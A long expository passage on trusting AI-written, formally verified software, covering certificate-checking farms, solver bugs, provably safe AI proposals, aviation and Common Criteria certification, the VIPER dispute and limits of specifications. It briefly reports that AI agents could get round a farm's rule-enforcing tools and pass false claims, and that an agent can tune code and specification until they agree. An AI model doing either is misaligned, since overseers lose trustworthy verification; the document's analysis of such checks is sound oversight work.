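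Verus relies on a solver called Z3, so the fast checkers at first depended on the kind of program they were supposed to check. The agents therefore modified Z3 to produce certificates, and the farm checked every answer Verus had received from Z3. The reference checkers do not depend on Verus, which makes this process less circular. All 3,726 queries, from 20 packages of Rust code, passed. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the other 16 went through a separate process with only one checker. Checking took about as long as Verus's own verification, so it roughly doubles the total running time.

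The perfect score comes from a narrow set of code. The farm's own three checkers account for 3,533 of the queries. The other 17 packages are small examples, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features. The result shows that the method works on the code it was designed for, but how well it would work on other people's code is unknown.

The farm also checked clingo, a solver that finds solutions to systems of rules. Security analysts use such solvers to search for attacks on a protocol, so "no solution" can mean "no attack". Clingo was set to write proofs in 15,693 runs. Both checkers accepted the proof in 15,662 of them, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

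Tests against the verified checkers and other independent tools exposed faults in three established proof checkers and five solvers, which is a good reason not to trust such tools by default. One program distributed with the checker drat-trim accepts "contradiction" as a final step with no clauses to support it, as if step 6 above gave no reason. The main drat-trim program reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8 and finds a contradiction between "x8" and "not x10". Z3 and clasp, the solver inside clingo, returned "unsatisfiable" for some problems that have solutions. Philipp reported the new faults on 18 November 2026, and clasp's maintainers fixed theirs within three days.

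The most instructive fault was in a new solver called Sundance. Given a script that states x = 1, withdraws that statement and then states x = 2, Sundance ignores the withdrawal and reports a contradiction. Its certificate is valid, and one of the farm's verified checkers accepts it, but it proves something about a different problem. To catch this, a checker has to read the original problem itself, as the kernel does in step 4 of proof-carrying code. The farm's checkers for Verus queries do this.

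Solvers, certificates and the agents' own reports no longer need to be trusted. The following things still do:

| Still trusted | What could go wrong | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | They may not match what the user meant | Review by a person and by AI agents |
| Isabelle's kernel and the compilers | A false theorem gets through, or the compiled program differs from the proved one | The two checkers use different compilers |
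| The part of Verus that translates Rust into logic | Philipp knows of three bugs that let false statements pass | A checker that does not use Verus also has to accept each certificate |
| Parsers that read the input | The checker works on the wrong problem | A second parser or extra testing |
| Code that prints the verdict | The screen shows "verified" after a rejection | The farm freezes this code too |
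| Tools that enforce the farm's rules | An agent gets round a rule | Tests of the tools |

Philipp also tested whether these safeguards would stop false claims. The verified checkers let none through, but some of the ordinary tools that enforce the rules let false claims pass. Philipp repaired those tools, but warns that they may still miss attempts that nobody has thought of.

With the farm, a person has to read about 5,100 lines of specification, half of which are copies of the other half, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The Isabelle specification for the format in the four-clause example is 26 lines long. It guarantees that if the checker accepts a certificate, no solution exists. A checker that rejected every certificate would also satisfy it, so someone still has to notice what is missing from even a short specification.

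### Standards that a program can read

Much security software implements a public standard, such as the rules for an encrypted connection. Each developer or AI agent currently reads the standard's prose and writes a separate formal version of it. Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* describes two mistakes made in this way, in a collection of software about which a verifier had proved 49,280 statements.

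One error was in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The agent packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The other was in code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The standard requires each key to be computed from four values in the order K, H, X, session identifier, and the agent swapped H and X. Both programs passed every proof because nobody had specified the properties they violated. Official test data exposed the encoding error. The SSH connection appeared to start normally, and the mistake was discovered only when the established program OpenSSH could not read the first encrypted message.

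Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish a machine-readable specification alongside the prose and test data. Experts would translate each standard once, and every producer's tools could use the result. Lahiri's 3DGen already uses AI agents to translate the prose of internet standards. A translation from the standards body would have more authority, and its mistakes would at least be the same for everyone.

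Publishing the specification would not have been enough to catch either fault, though, because the agents had proved only that the two programs were free of run-time errors such as overflows. To benefit from a formal standard, they would also have had to prove that the code computes what the standard requires, which they did for only a few simpler parts of the collection.

Formal text in a standard can also be wrong. Philipp found that one formal definition in SMT-LIB, the standard language for communicating with solvers, has a misplaced parenthesis and cannot be parsed. Another, read literally, differs from Z3 on 12,867 inputs. A standards body would need to run its specification against working software before publishing it.

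### Guaranteed safety, and who chooses the policy

The most ambitious version of this view applies it to AI systems themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only code that carries a proof of safety. Machines that make DNA, for example, would check a proof before acting. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. They cite a checker for the Metamath system that has only 300 lines of Python. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem, so people would not have to trust the AI or understand how it works.

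Tegmark and Omohundro insist on proof because computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events violates it. A capable enough AI might find that sequence. But they think neural networks are too messy to verify easily, so they expect AI systems to turn what they have learned into ordinary code first. Nobody knows whether this is possible for the most capable systems.

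*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of such proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model. The paper too argues that people don't need to understand the AI or the proof, only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines long.

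A small checker is a convincing reason to trust the proof, but it doesn't make the world model or the specification right. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%. The specification can be even harder to get right. They say that engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts.

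Someone also has to choose the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set by collective deliberation. Tegmark and Omohundro write that society would agree on safety standards, as it does for new medicines, and that hardware would enforce them automatically. They suggest formal voting rules for changing the standards, but someone would have to choose those rules too. They also warn that technical safety work will be useless if the first company to build a superintelligent AI captures its government.

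The same question arises with ordinary software. The kernel's designer chose the policy for packet filters, which was reasonable because the kernel was what needed protection. PC3's users choose from a list that someone else wrote, or their employer chooses for them. A phone maker could require a proof that apps never read a user's messages without permission, or that they never offer a way to pay outside the maker's own shop, and a checker would enforce either rule equally well. *P$^{3}$* (2026), which describes AI agents that plan a program and its proof together, leaves users who write their own specifications fully responsible for whether these are adequate. Most people cannot write a specification, so they depend on whoever wrote the policy and on anyone competent who has examined it for them.

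## The case for leaving the reading to auditors and certifiers

Airline passengers already depend on other people's reading in this way. They never see the requirements for the flight-control software, but they know that its makers had to satisfy an authority before the aircraft could carry anyone. The same arrangement could work for AI-generated software. Users would not have to read specifications, provided that somebody competent did and had to answer for the result. For the bank transfer, it might go like this:

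1. The producer gives an auditor the specification, the proof, the code and the list of assumptions, none of which has to be public.
2. The auditor runs the proof through an independent checker and compares the specification with what the bank promises its customers.
3. The auditor signs an opinion that names the exact version of the program, the specification and the assumptions.
4. If the opinion is wrong, the auditor pays damages or loses the right to sign.

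Anyone with the files could repeat the first half of step 2. The auditor's job is the second half, judging whether the specification is adequate, which no proof can settle. Liability helps here because an auditor who would have to pay if an ownership rule were missing has a strong motive to check for it.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. ISO/IEC's names for the upper levels run from "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" at level 4 to "formally verified design and tested" at level 7. DCSSI, then France's information-security agency, explains how it handled the formal part in *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008).

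The developer first writes a *security target*, which lists the product's security objectives and the functions meant to achieve them. For a bank, one objective might be that customers cannot spend each other's money, and the matching function would check who owns the account before each transfer. The developer then formally models some of these objectives and functions and proves that the functions achieve the objectives.

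An evaluation laboratory reads all this. The developer has to give it the model, the proof and a document that justifies the choice of tools, explains how the model corresponds to the security target, and defends every assumption that the proof uses without proving. The laboratory then does the following:

- It searches the scientific literature for known weaknesses in the method, such as ways to introduce a paradox.
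- It tests the proof with the developer's tools and checks any proofs on paper.
- It checks that the assumptions do not contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.
- It writes its own ideal list of properties that the model should contain, and compares this with what the developer modelled.

The ideal list is the most valuable of these. A laboratory that had written "only the owner can move money" on its list would have noticed that the rule was missing from Farchi's specification in Z. Under the international criteria in force from 2006, however, a laboratory had no grounds to object to what the developer chose to model. France kept the comparison between the list and the specification as a national rule.

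The certification body, which issues the certificate, may relax the laboratory's verdict after looking at models it accepted in the past. If the developer promises to do better next time, it may also consider whether the modelling is worth the cost to the developer. Two products can therefore hold certificates at the same level although their developers proved quite different amounts.

The proof covers only the part of the security target that the developer modelled. The laboratory checks only that the rest does not contradict the model. The proof also extends only to the functional specification, which describes what the product's security functions do, and does not cover the code. The phrase "formally verified design" is accurate, but a buyer could easily miss that it refers only to the design.

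### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the aviation industry's standard for software in aircraft, and DO-333 is its supplement on formal methods. Both date from 2011. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts them as one way, though not the only way, to meet its requirements (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

Under DO-178C, engineers turn the requirements for a system into high-level requirements for its software, and then into low-level ones that are precise enough to program from. They must show that the finished program meets both, traditionally by testing it. DO-333 allows proof to replace some of the tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus did this for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes the low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions,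 and a tool tries to prove that each C function meets them. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than testing each function, particularly when the code changes later. Their co-authors include Airbus staff and the paper promotes the method, so the savings may be overstated.

Replacing tests with proofs has a hidden cost. If the tests for every requirement pass but some of the code has never run, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. A proof gives no such warning. DO-333 therefore asks the producer to show four other things:

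| What the producer must show | What it would mean for the transfer |
|---|---|
| Each requirement is fully proved, and each assumption is justified | Justify the assumption that nothing else changes the balances during a transfer |
| The requirements specify an output for every input | Specify what happens if A holds less than 30 |
| No output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on | Show that a transfer from A to B cannot affect C's balance |
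| No code lacks a requirement | Review the code for anything that no requirement explains |

Version 2 of the transfer specification fails the second check. Suppose A holds 20 and B holds 50. Version 2 has no specific rule for this case, so it requires only that the total stay at 70 and that neither balance be negative. A program could meet both requirements by moving all of B's money to A. An auditor who works through every case would find this, but a casual reader might consider only the example in which A holds 100.

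A specification that ignores who owns the account would pass the same check, because it still specifies an output for every input, even when that output is wrong. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, in which Brown, Delseny and colleagues described a draft of the supplement in 2010, says that the producer must also use review or analysis to show that each formal statement faithfully represents the original natural-language requirement.

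The producer's own engineers do most of this reading. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), its staff mainly take samples, for example by following a requirement through the design and code to the test results. They can delegate reviews to authorised people outside the agency. The number of reviews, "if any", depends partly on how critical the software is, how novel its design is and how experienced the producer is. The producer submits a prescribed set of documents and has to supply others only on request. So the certifier checks that the producer has done the reading properly and repeats only a little of it.

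This seems to work. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. That record is impressive, but it excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement. Brown and colleagues say that most software errors are now generally thought to come from requirements. Projects can also spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development, a cost few makers of ordinary software would accept.

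Software can be approved without a proof of the whole program. Airbus still tests timing, interaction with hardware, and the high-level requirements, which its engineers write in ordinary language. A proof about source code counts towards approval only if the producer also shows that the compiler preserved the proved property. The producer must also justify relying on the proof tool. In a study for NASA, Wagner and Cofer examined whether producers could have a small certificate checker approved instead of the large tool that finds the proof. This is the same idea as Philipp's verification farm.

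### VIPER

In the 1980s, a British microprocessor called VIPER went on sale as a proven design before anyone outside the project had confirmed the proof. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, gives the fullest account of what followed. In 1986 a government advisory council had suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, of the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), were designing a chip for such systems. They described it at four levels:

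- Level A defined what each instruction should do.
- Level B added the steps within each instruction.
- Level C set out the main components and the behaviour of each.
- Level D described the logic gates in enough detail to make the chip.

A chain of proofs linking the four levels would show that the gates carried out the instructions as level A defined them. In its main paper, at the end of 1986, RSRE claimed that formal methods had been used to prove this, but also made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. Sales began anyway, with two large electronics firms agreeing to make prototypes and a small company, Charter Technologies, signing a contract in 1988 to sell the software tools. The technical press reported that VIPER had been proved free of design faults.

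Meanwhile, Avra Cohn at Cambridge was checking the upper part of the chain by computer, under a contract from RSRE. Cullyer's pencil-and-paper proof linking levels A and B had taken three weeks. Cohn's complete version took six person-months and more than a million steps. Cohn then began a proof linking A to C, but concluded after seven million steps that finishing it would take much more work. Cohn also worried that the advertising gave a false sense of security, since no proof could show that level A matched the designers' intentions or that the physical chip matched level D.

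NASA then commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company. By MacKenzie's account, Brock and Hunt accepted only Cohn's link between A and B as a formal proof in their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991). RSRE had checked the link between C and D by simulation and going through cases, but Brock and Hunt found no proof that RSRE had considered every case. They described VIPER as "intensively simulated and informally checked". Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of their draft.

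VIPER was already selling badly, partly because it was slow and buyers preferred chips they knew. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

That May, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would take full responsibility for any deaths or damage caused by VIPER design errors in the ministry's own safety-critical systems. The minister made no such promise, replying that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that any question of responsibility would be dealt with under the law (Hansard, 1991). The ministry still considered VIPER the best design available for such systems, although it was not using the chip in any of them.

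The word "proved" had come to mean several things. To the ministry, it meant that RSRE had used the best methods available. Brock and Hunt wanted every link to be formal and complete. Buyers who read the trade press would have expected a chip with no design faults, which even a complete proof could not have guaranteed. A signed opinion could have prevented much of the confusion by stating which links had been formally proved and that RSRE had used simulation and less formal arguments for the rest.

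The dispute also shows a gap in the fourth step of the scheme. An auditor liable only for harm would have owed nothing over VIPER, which had no known errors and had hurt nobody. Charter was complaining about the claim itself, so auditors would have to be liable for false statements about a proof even if the software works.

MacKenzie's *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* predicts that people will one day go to court over the internal structure of formal proofs. Small public checkers make this less likely because both sides can run the same one. A lawsuit today would more likely be about the specification or the assumptions.

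### Assurance cases

VIPER had a proof for one link and weaker evidence for the others, which is normal for large systems. An *assurance case* sets out such mixed evidence as a structured argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this program is fit for use", and divides that claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a proof, a test or somebody's judgement. An auditor can then see which parts depend on judgement.

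*Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) proposes that coding agents write a similar argument for each program they produce. The paper assumes that the agent knows nothing reliable, so it treats each claim as a guess. Tools check as many of the claims as they can and the logic that connects them. Everything else goes on a checklist for the user. If every item on the list is true, the program does what the user asked.

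In their example, Alice wants a program that looks for signs of money laundering in bank accounts. She has three requirements:

- For each account, the program must return a whole-number risk score, a decision and a list of reasons.
- The score and the decision must follow good practice in the field.
- The reasons must not be speculative or accusatory.

No tool can reliably recognise an accusation, so the agent divides the third requirement into two claims. One claim is that the program can give only seven fixed sentences as reasons, which a tool can confirm from the code. The other is that none of the seven is speculative or accusatory, which Alice can check by reading them instead of every possible output. The second requirement is harder to reduce, because the agent gives low, medium and high risks the weights 1, 3 and 6, and someone who knows about money laundering has to decide whether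 these are sensible.

The example also contains a mistake that an auditor should catch. Alice asked for a whole number, but the formal version of her request allows any real number, and the program rounds its score to two decimal places. A tool would confirm that the program meets this weaker requirement. Alice could still notice the mistake, because the checklist includes confirming that the formal version matches her request. She would also have to decide about the seven sentences, since one of them, that certain factors "may explain some observed activity", sounds like speculation.

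Murphy and colleagues are still building the system and have not yet tested it on users. It could make an auditor's work much more manageable, but the auditor still has to read the checklist critically.

### Whether auditors can be independent, and keep up

An auditor whom the producer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not get the next job. This matters little for the proof, since anyone else can run the checker, but a great deal for the specification, where the auditor has to look for omissions that the producer would rather not hear about. Murphy and colleagues point out that reviewers inside a company have a similar problem, because rejecting an explanation may mean doing some programming themselves.

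VIPER's most useful critics had a motive to find faults, because NASA commissioned their review and their company was developing a verified microprocessor of its own. The chip's chief designer agreed with their criticism, although a rival's criticism can be unfair. This suggests that the auditor's opinion, and preferably the specification too, should be public so that competitors can challenge them. A public body overseeing the auditor also helps, but it can be lenient too, as the French certification body's power to consider the developer's costs shows.

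There may also be too few qualified people. An auditor of banking software has to understand both formal logic and banking. AI can relieve part of any shortage, since agents now write and repair proofs much faster than Cohn could, and running a checker takes no expertise. It is harder for AI to replace a person who knows what a bank owes its customers and will accept the blame for getting it wrong.

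Speed is a harder problem. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of a workshop of researchers and engineers that AI now produces too much code for traditional human auditing to be possible. It adds that tired reviewers trust the machine too much and miss subtle faults. In aviation, the producer handles a change by doing an impact analysis to find what it affects, then verifying those parts again. This suits aircraft, but if a person had to do each analysis, it would be far too slow for a program that agents rewrite every day.

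Auditors could avoid most of this work by giving an opinion on the specification and leaving the code to the checker. As long as the specification and assumptions stay the same, each new version needs only a new proof. An auditor of lean-zip, for example, would have had to read its round-trip theorem only once. But the opinion would also have to list measurements of whatever the theorem leaves out, such as the size of the compressed files. The producer would have to repeat those measurements for every release.

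A new feature needs a new opinion from the auditor, even if the old proof still holds. For example, when Farchi added scheduled transfers to the banking program, an auditor would have had to ask for another requirement, that the transfers happen on the right day.

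## The case that the specification is the weakest part

An auditor's opinion, like a user's reading or another program's check, is only as good as the specification it is based on. Sceptics have argued since the 1970s that most software will never have a good specification. Much of what they wrote applies to specifications, although they first aimed the argument at proofs and were wrong about what would happen to proofs.

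### Nobody discusses a program proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that publishing a proof does not by itself make mathematicians believe a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If the result survives, other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and any of them may find a mistake. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

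Program proofs get no such attention. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody would read it, so people could only believe the result blindly or not at all. They also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever report success on a real program.

That prediction failed, as CompCert, seL4 and xv6 show. The point about reading is also much weaker now, because a small checker that many people have examined can check the 20,000 lines. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) adds that mathematicians now need the same help. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. They believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly, and Hales started a project to check it by computer.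 Georges Gonthier produced a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe's proof had been wrong.

However, De Millo and colleagues also compared a specification to a theorem and a program to its proof. Mathematicians discuss what a theorem states as well as how to prove it, and one of the paper's examples shows why they need to. Euler's formula for the corners, edges and faces of a solid is V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame, with a hole through the middle, gives 0. Mathematicians reformulated Euler's statement repeatedly for almost two hundred years before it settled. It had lacked a precondition, as did version 2 of the transfer, which did not account for customers who pay themselves.

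According to *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Few specifications get that much scrutiny. seL4's did because seL4 is famous, but nobody outside a shop will spend a week on the specification of its ordering system, and that specification may have changed by the following week.

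The argument that the specification is the weakest part holds for specifications written for a single program, but it is much weaker for shared ones. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, calls the development of large specifications "largely a social process". It estimates that 100 to 120 person-years would produce eight to ten such specifications for components that much of the world's software uses, such as processors, cryptographic libraries and databases. Many developers would build on each one, as mathematicians build on a theorem, and would run into its mistakes.

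AI makes another of the 1979 objections more serious. De Millo and colleagues held that proving a program meets its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, developers who find a mismatch often change whichever is easier. An AI agent that writes both can keep adjusting them until they agree, before any person has looked at either. The objection is too strong, since a specification copied from the code is still an accurate summary that a reader can judge. But in that case the proof provides no evidence that the program does what anybody wanted. Hickey's Salt method avoids this by settling the requirements before any code exists.

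### A proof is about a model

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove things about it. A running program is a physical process, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a reply in Communications of the ACM, ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised one in 1969, when he wrote that people could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. But Hoare's sentence referred to running the program "in any given environment".

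Barwise gave a better reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He argued that all applied mathematics concerns models of the world, and people still use it successfully. Models of computers are better than most, because people designed computers and know how they work. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, agrees, and thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to stop testing altogether.

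Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Every program, including one running on a real machine, meets a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes a single step. Verification is therefore possible, although it is worthless with such a specification.

Barwise was much less confident about models of a program's surroundings than about models of the computer. Many faults in released software occur even though the program does exactly what its designers specified, because the designers failed to foresee some situation or something that users would do. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user, since a good model might have to cover what she believes about the program, what she wants from it and how well she can handle a mouse.

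### Software that nobody has defined

De Millo and Lipton returned to the subject in 2010, in *Communications of the ACM*'s *Too Much Debate?*. They asked where the formal specifications were for Windows 7, or for the thousands of iPhone apps downloaded every day, and answered that they did not exist. That could have meant that specifications weren't worth writing while proofs were so expensive. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* makes the stronger claim that, outside a few fields, nobody could write a precise and coherent one. Galois has a commercial interest in the subject because it does verification work for clients (Dodds (2024), in *Proofs in the Wild*, describes it as a contract research shop), but an essay saying that few systems suit its methods does little to promote that work.

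The essay contrasts a compiler with a web browser. Verifying GCC, a large and widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but researchers know what they would have to prove because they have already proved it for another compiler, CompCert. Nobody has an equivalent statement of what to prove for a browser or a word processor.

PDF ought to be easier to specify, since it has a published standard and an association that maintains it. But if a file won't open, people blame the program reading it, not the program that made it. Every PDF reader therefore tries to repair faulty files, and each does so slightly differently, so two readers may interpret the same file differently. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection of PDFs as either good or bad. It spent several years working with the association on a formal specification, but the result captured neither what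 existing readers do nor what they ought to do.

Galois' clients have the same difficulty with their own systems. When Galois asks for a specification, they may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois finds that the system doesn't match the specification, the clients reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. They often don't know whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, because they have never thought about it.

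According to Galois, the most useful specifications tend to have five features:

- The mathematics is simple.
- People or tools can reason about the system from the specification alone.
- There is a clear boundary between the system and everything else.
- Designers and users agree on it.
- It changes little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels fit this list well. So does lean-zip, which makes it a poor guide to how the same approach would work for an online shop. A bank's software fits the list only in part. Everyone agrees what should happen when 30 moves from account A to account B, but probably nobody has decided what the app should show if the connection fails halfway through.

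The length of a specification is a separate, less serious problem. De Millo and colleagues mentioned that the French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. A checker can easily handle a table that long, and a person could compare it with the pay agreement, though that would be tedious. A browser's specification is harder to check because there is often nothing to compare it with.

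Galois' argument is convincing about complete specifications, but a useful specification does not have to be complete, or even written for a particular program. Galois' own example is Rust, a programming language whose compiler includes a "borrow checker" that tracks which parts of a program may use each piece of memory and rejects code that might misuse it. A program in the safe part of Rust is guaranteed not to cause memory errors, and nobody has to define what the program is for. A browser could have this guarantee even though nobody can define a browser. Necula and Lee's four rules for packet filters worked the same way.

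Trying to formalise software can also expose bugs without any agreement on what is correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 model one of the company's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, some in the timing of simultaneous operations. Such a run does not show that the code is correct, because Claude wrote the model and nobody had established that it matched the code. Tolmach and Klaus, who insist on this point, have an interest in it because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services.

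Galois expects verified compilers and kernels to follow fairly quickly once proofs take little effort, with progress stalling after that because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want". An AI system can at least ask people what they want, as ChatGPT did when it asked Farchi whether a balance could go negative, and a bank can answer that question. But Galois' clients couldn't answer many such questions, and an AI that asks them faster won't change that.

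### What resists formal statement

People may also know what they want and still be unable to put it into logic. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) points out that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't help much. The table sorts some things a bank's customers might want from its app.

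| What customers want | Expressible? | What a specification can require | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | Yes | No input makes the app read or write outside its own memory | Nothing, if the system model is right |
| Correct transfers | Yes | A falls by 30, B rises by 30 and no other balance changes | Nothing, once someone has covered the unusual cases |
| Privacy | Partly | The app sends contact details only after the customer taps "agree" | Whether the customer understood the request |
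| Fair lending | Partly | The bank approves the same share of applicants from each group | Whether that is what "fair" should mean |
| Safety from attack | Partly | No message from the network can move money without the owner's key | Attacks that the system model leaves out |
| A screen that is easy to use | No | Only substitutes, such as a maximum response time | Whether customers can find what they need |
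| Explanations that don't sound accusing | No | Only that every explanation comes from an approved list | How the approved sentences sound to a customer |

Fairness is hard to specify because people can formalise it in several conflicting ways. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one town would repay a loan, but only 30 of 100 from another. A bank that could predict this perfectly might lend to exactly those who would repay, approving 60% of applicants from the first town and 30% from the second. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. A checker could enforce either perfect selection or equal rates, but no program can satisfy both in this case, and logic does not determine which is fairer.

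Usability is a little easier to verify than the 1979 paper suggested. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in real systems, and called these "by definition unverifiable". But a tool can prove that every failed transfer produces a message that names the right account. The bank still has to test the message with customers to find out whether they understand it.

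Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "secure". A secure system may withstand the attacks people actually make over some period, every possible attack, or attackers with specified powers. Proofs usually concern attackers with specified powers, but most people who hear that a system is "proved secure" think of every possible attack. In 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 along with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though seL4's own FAQ explained that the proofs guarantee no such thing.

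Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, shows that a model can leave out processor behavior that matters for security. Suppose a program reads an item from a list only after checking that the item's number is in range. Before Spectre, someone could have proved that this code affects only certain parts of the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. But many modern processors save time by guessing the result of the check and reading the item before the check finishes. Even if the guess is wrong, the read leaves traces elsewhere in the cache that an attacker may be able to detect. The proof would still have been valid for its model, which did not include this guessing.

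Proofs can still protect against unknown attacks. A proof that no input can make a program write outside its memory covers every input, including those used in attacks that nobody has invented yet. The only attacks it doesn't cover are those that work by means outside the model.

### Silence in a specification

Specifications omit requirements that are easy to state as well as ones that are hard. Suppose a bank proves that its software never makes a payment the account's owner has not approved. Software that refuses every payment would satisfy this rule. So would software that refuses payments only from customers in a poor part of town, or that makes every approved payment correctly but also sends the details to an advertiser.

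To prevent wrong refusals, the specification needs a second rule requiring a payment to happen if the owner has approved it and the account holds enough money. The author then has to list every legitimate reason for refusal, such as a frozen account or suspected fraud. An author who forgets one will usually find out, because software that correctly refuses those payments will fail the proof. Forgetting the whole second rule causes no such failure. Mistakes that make a specification too weak are therefore harder to detect than those that make it too strict, and can go unnoticed for years.

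A specification can rule out extra outputs by listing everything the software may send and to whom, and forbidding the rest. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print in much this way. But such a list can cover only the kinds of output that the system model contains. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof that programs on a certain type of ARM processor cannot leak information to each other. The proof's model describes registers and memory but not time, so the theorem does not rule out timing attacks like the one in de Moura's encryption example.

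A specification also requires nothing in the cases its preconditions exclude. In an extreme example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The theorem therefore applies to no numbers and can be proved despite its false conclusion. Kamran and colleagues checked their preconditions for such contradictions, but that check would not catch a precondition that can be satisfied but excludes the difficult cases. Tolmach and Klaus also cite research in which AI-written specifications accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones.

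A specification with gaps still rules out whole classes of fault. John Dobson and Brian Randell made this point during the Fetzer dispute, writing that a proof shows only "that certain kinds of errors are not possible". In the bank example, customers could still be refused unfairly or lose their privacy, but the software would not pay out their money without their approval. That guarantee is useful as long as nobody assumes it covers everything else.

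People do make that mistake, and sometimes they remove other protections as a result. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect, meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse the failure when it comes. Their example was Euclid, a programming language for verified software. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A program with an incomplete specification would then have had no protection against the faults its author forgot to exclude.

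seL4's developers do the opposite. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, what they still test, and the answer included code that the proof takes on trust, configurations that the proof does not cover, and speed. They also test the verified code, partly to confirm that the interface it offers to other programs is the one they intended.

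## Whether readers can tell a wrong specification from a right one

A reader may notice a gap in a specification. Farchi noticed one gap in the banking specification but missed another. One reader is too few to judge by, but researchers have run experiments on larger groups. In some experiments people had to explain what a specification means, and in others they had to decide whether it was right, which they found much harder.

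### Explaining a specification

Snook (2001), in *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification*, interviewed experienced users of formal methods, who generally thought that software engineers could read a specification as easily as code. Snook tested this on 36 second-year computing students. Half received an uncommented Z specification of vehicles moving along a network of roads, and half received an uncommented Java program that did the same thing. The students explained in English what their text described and earned a mark for each correct point, such as that two vehicles cannot be in the same place.

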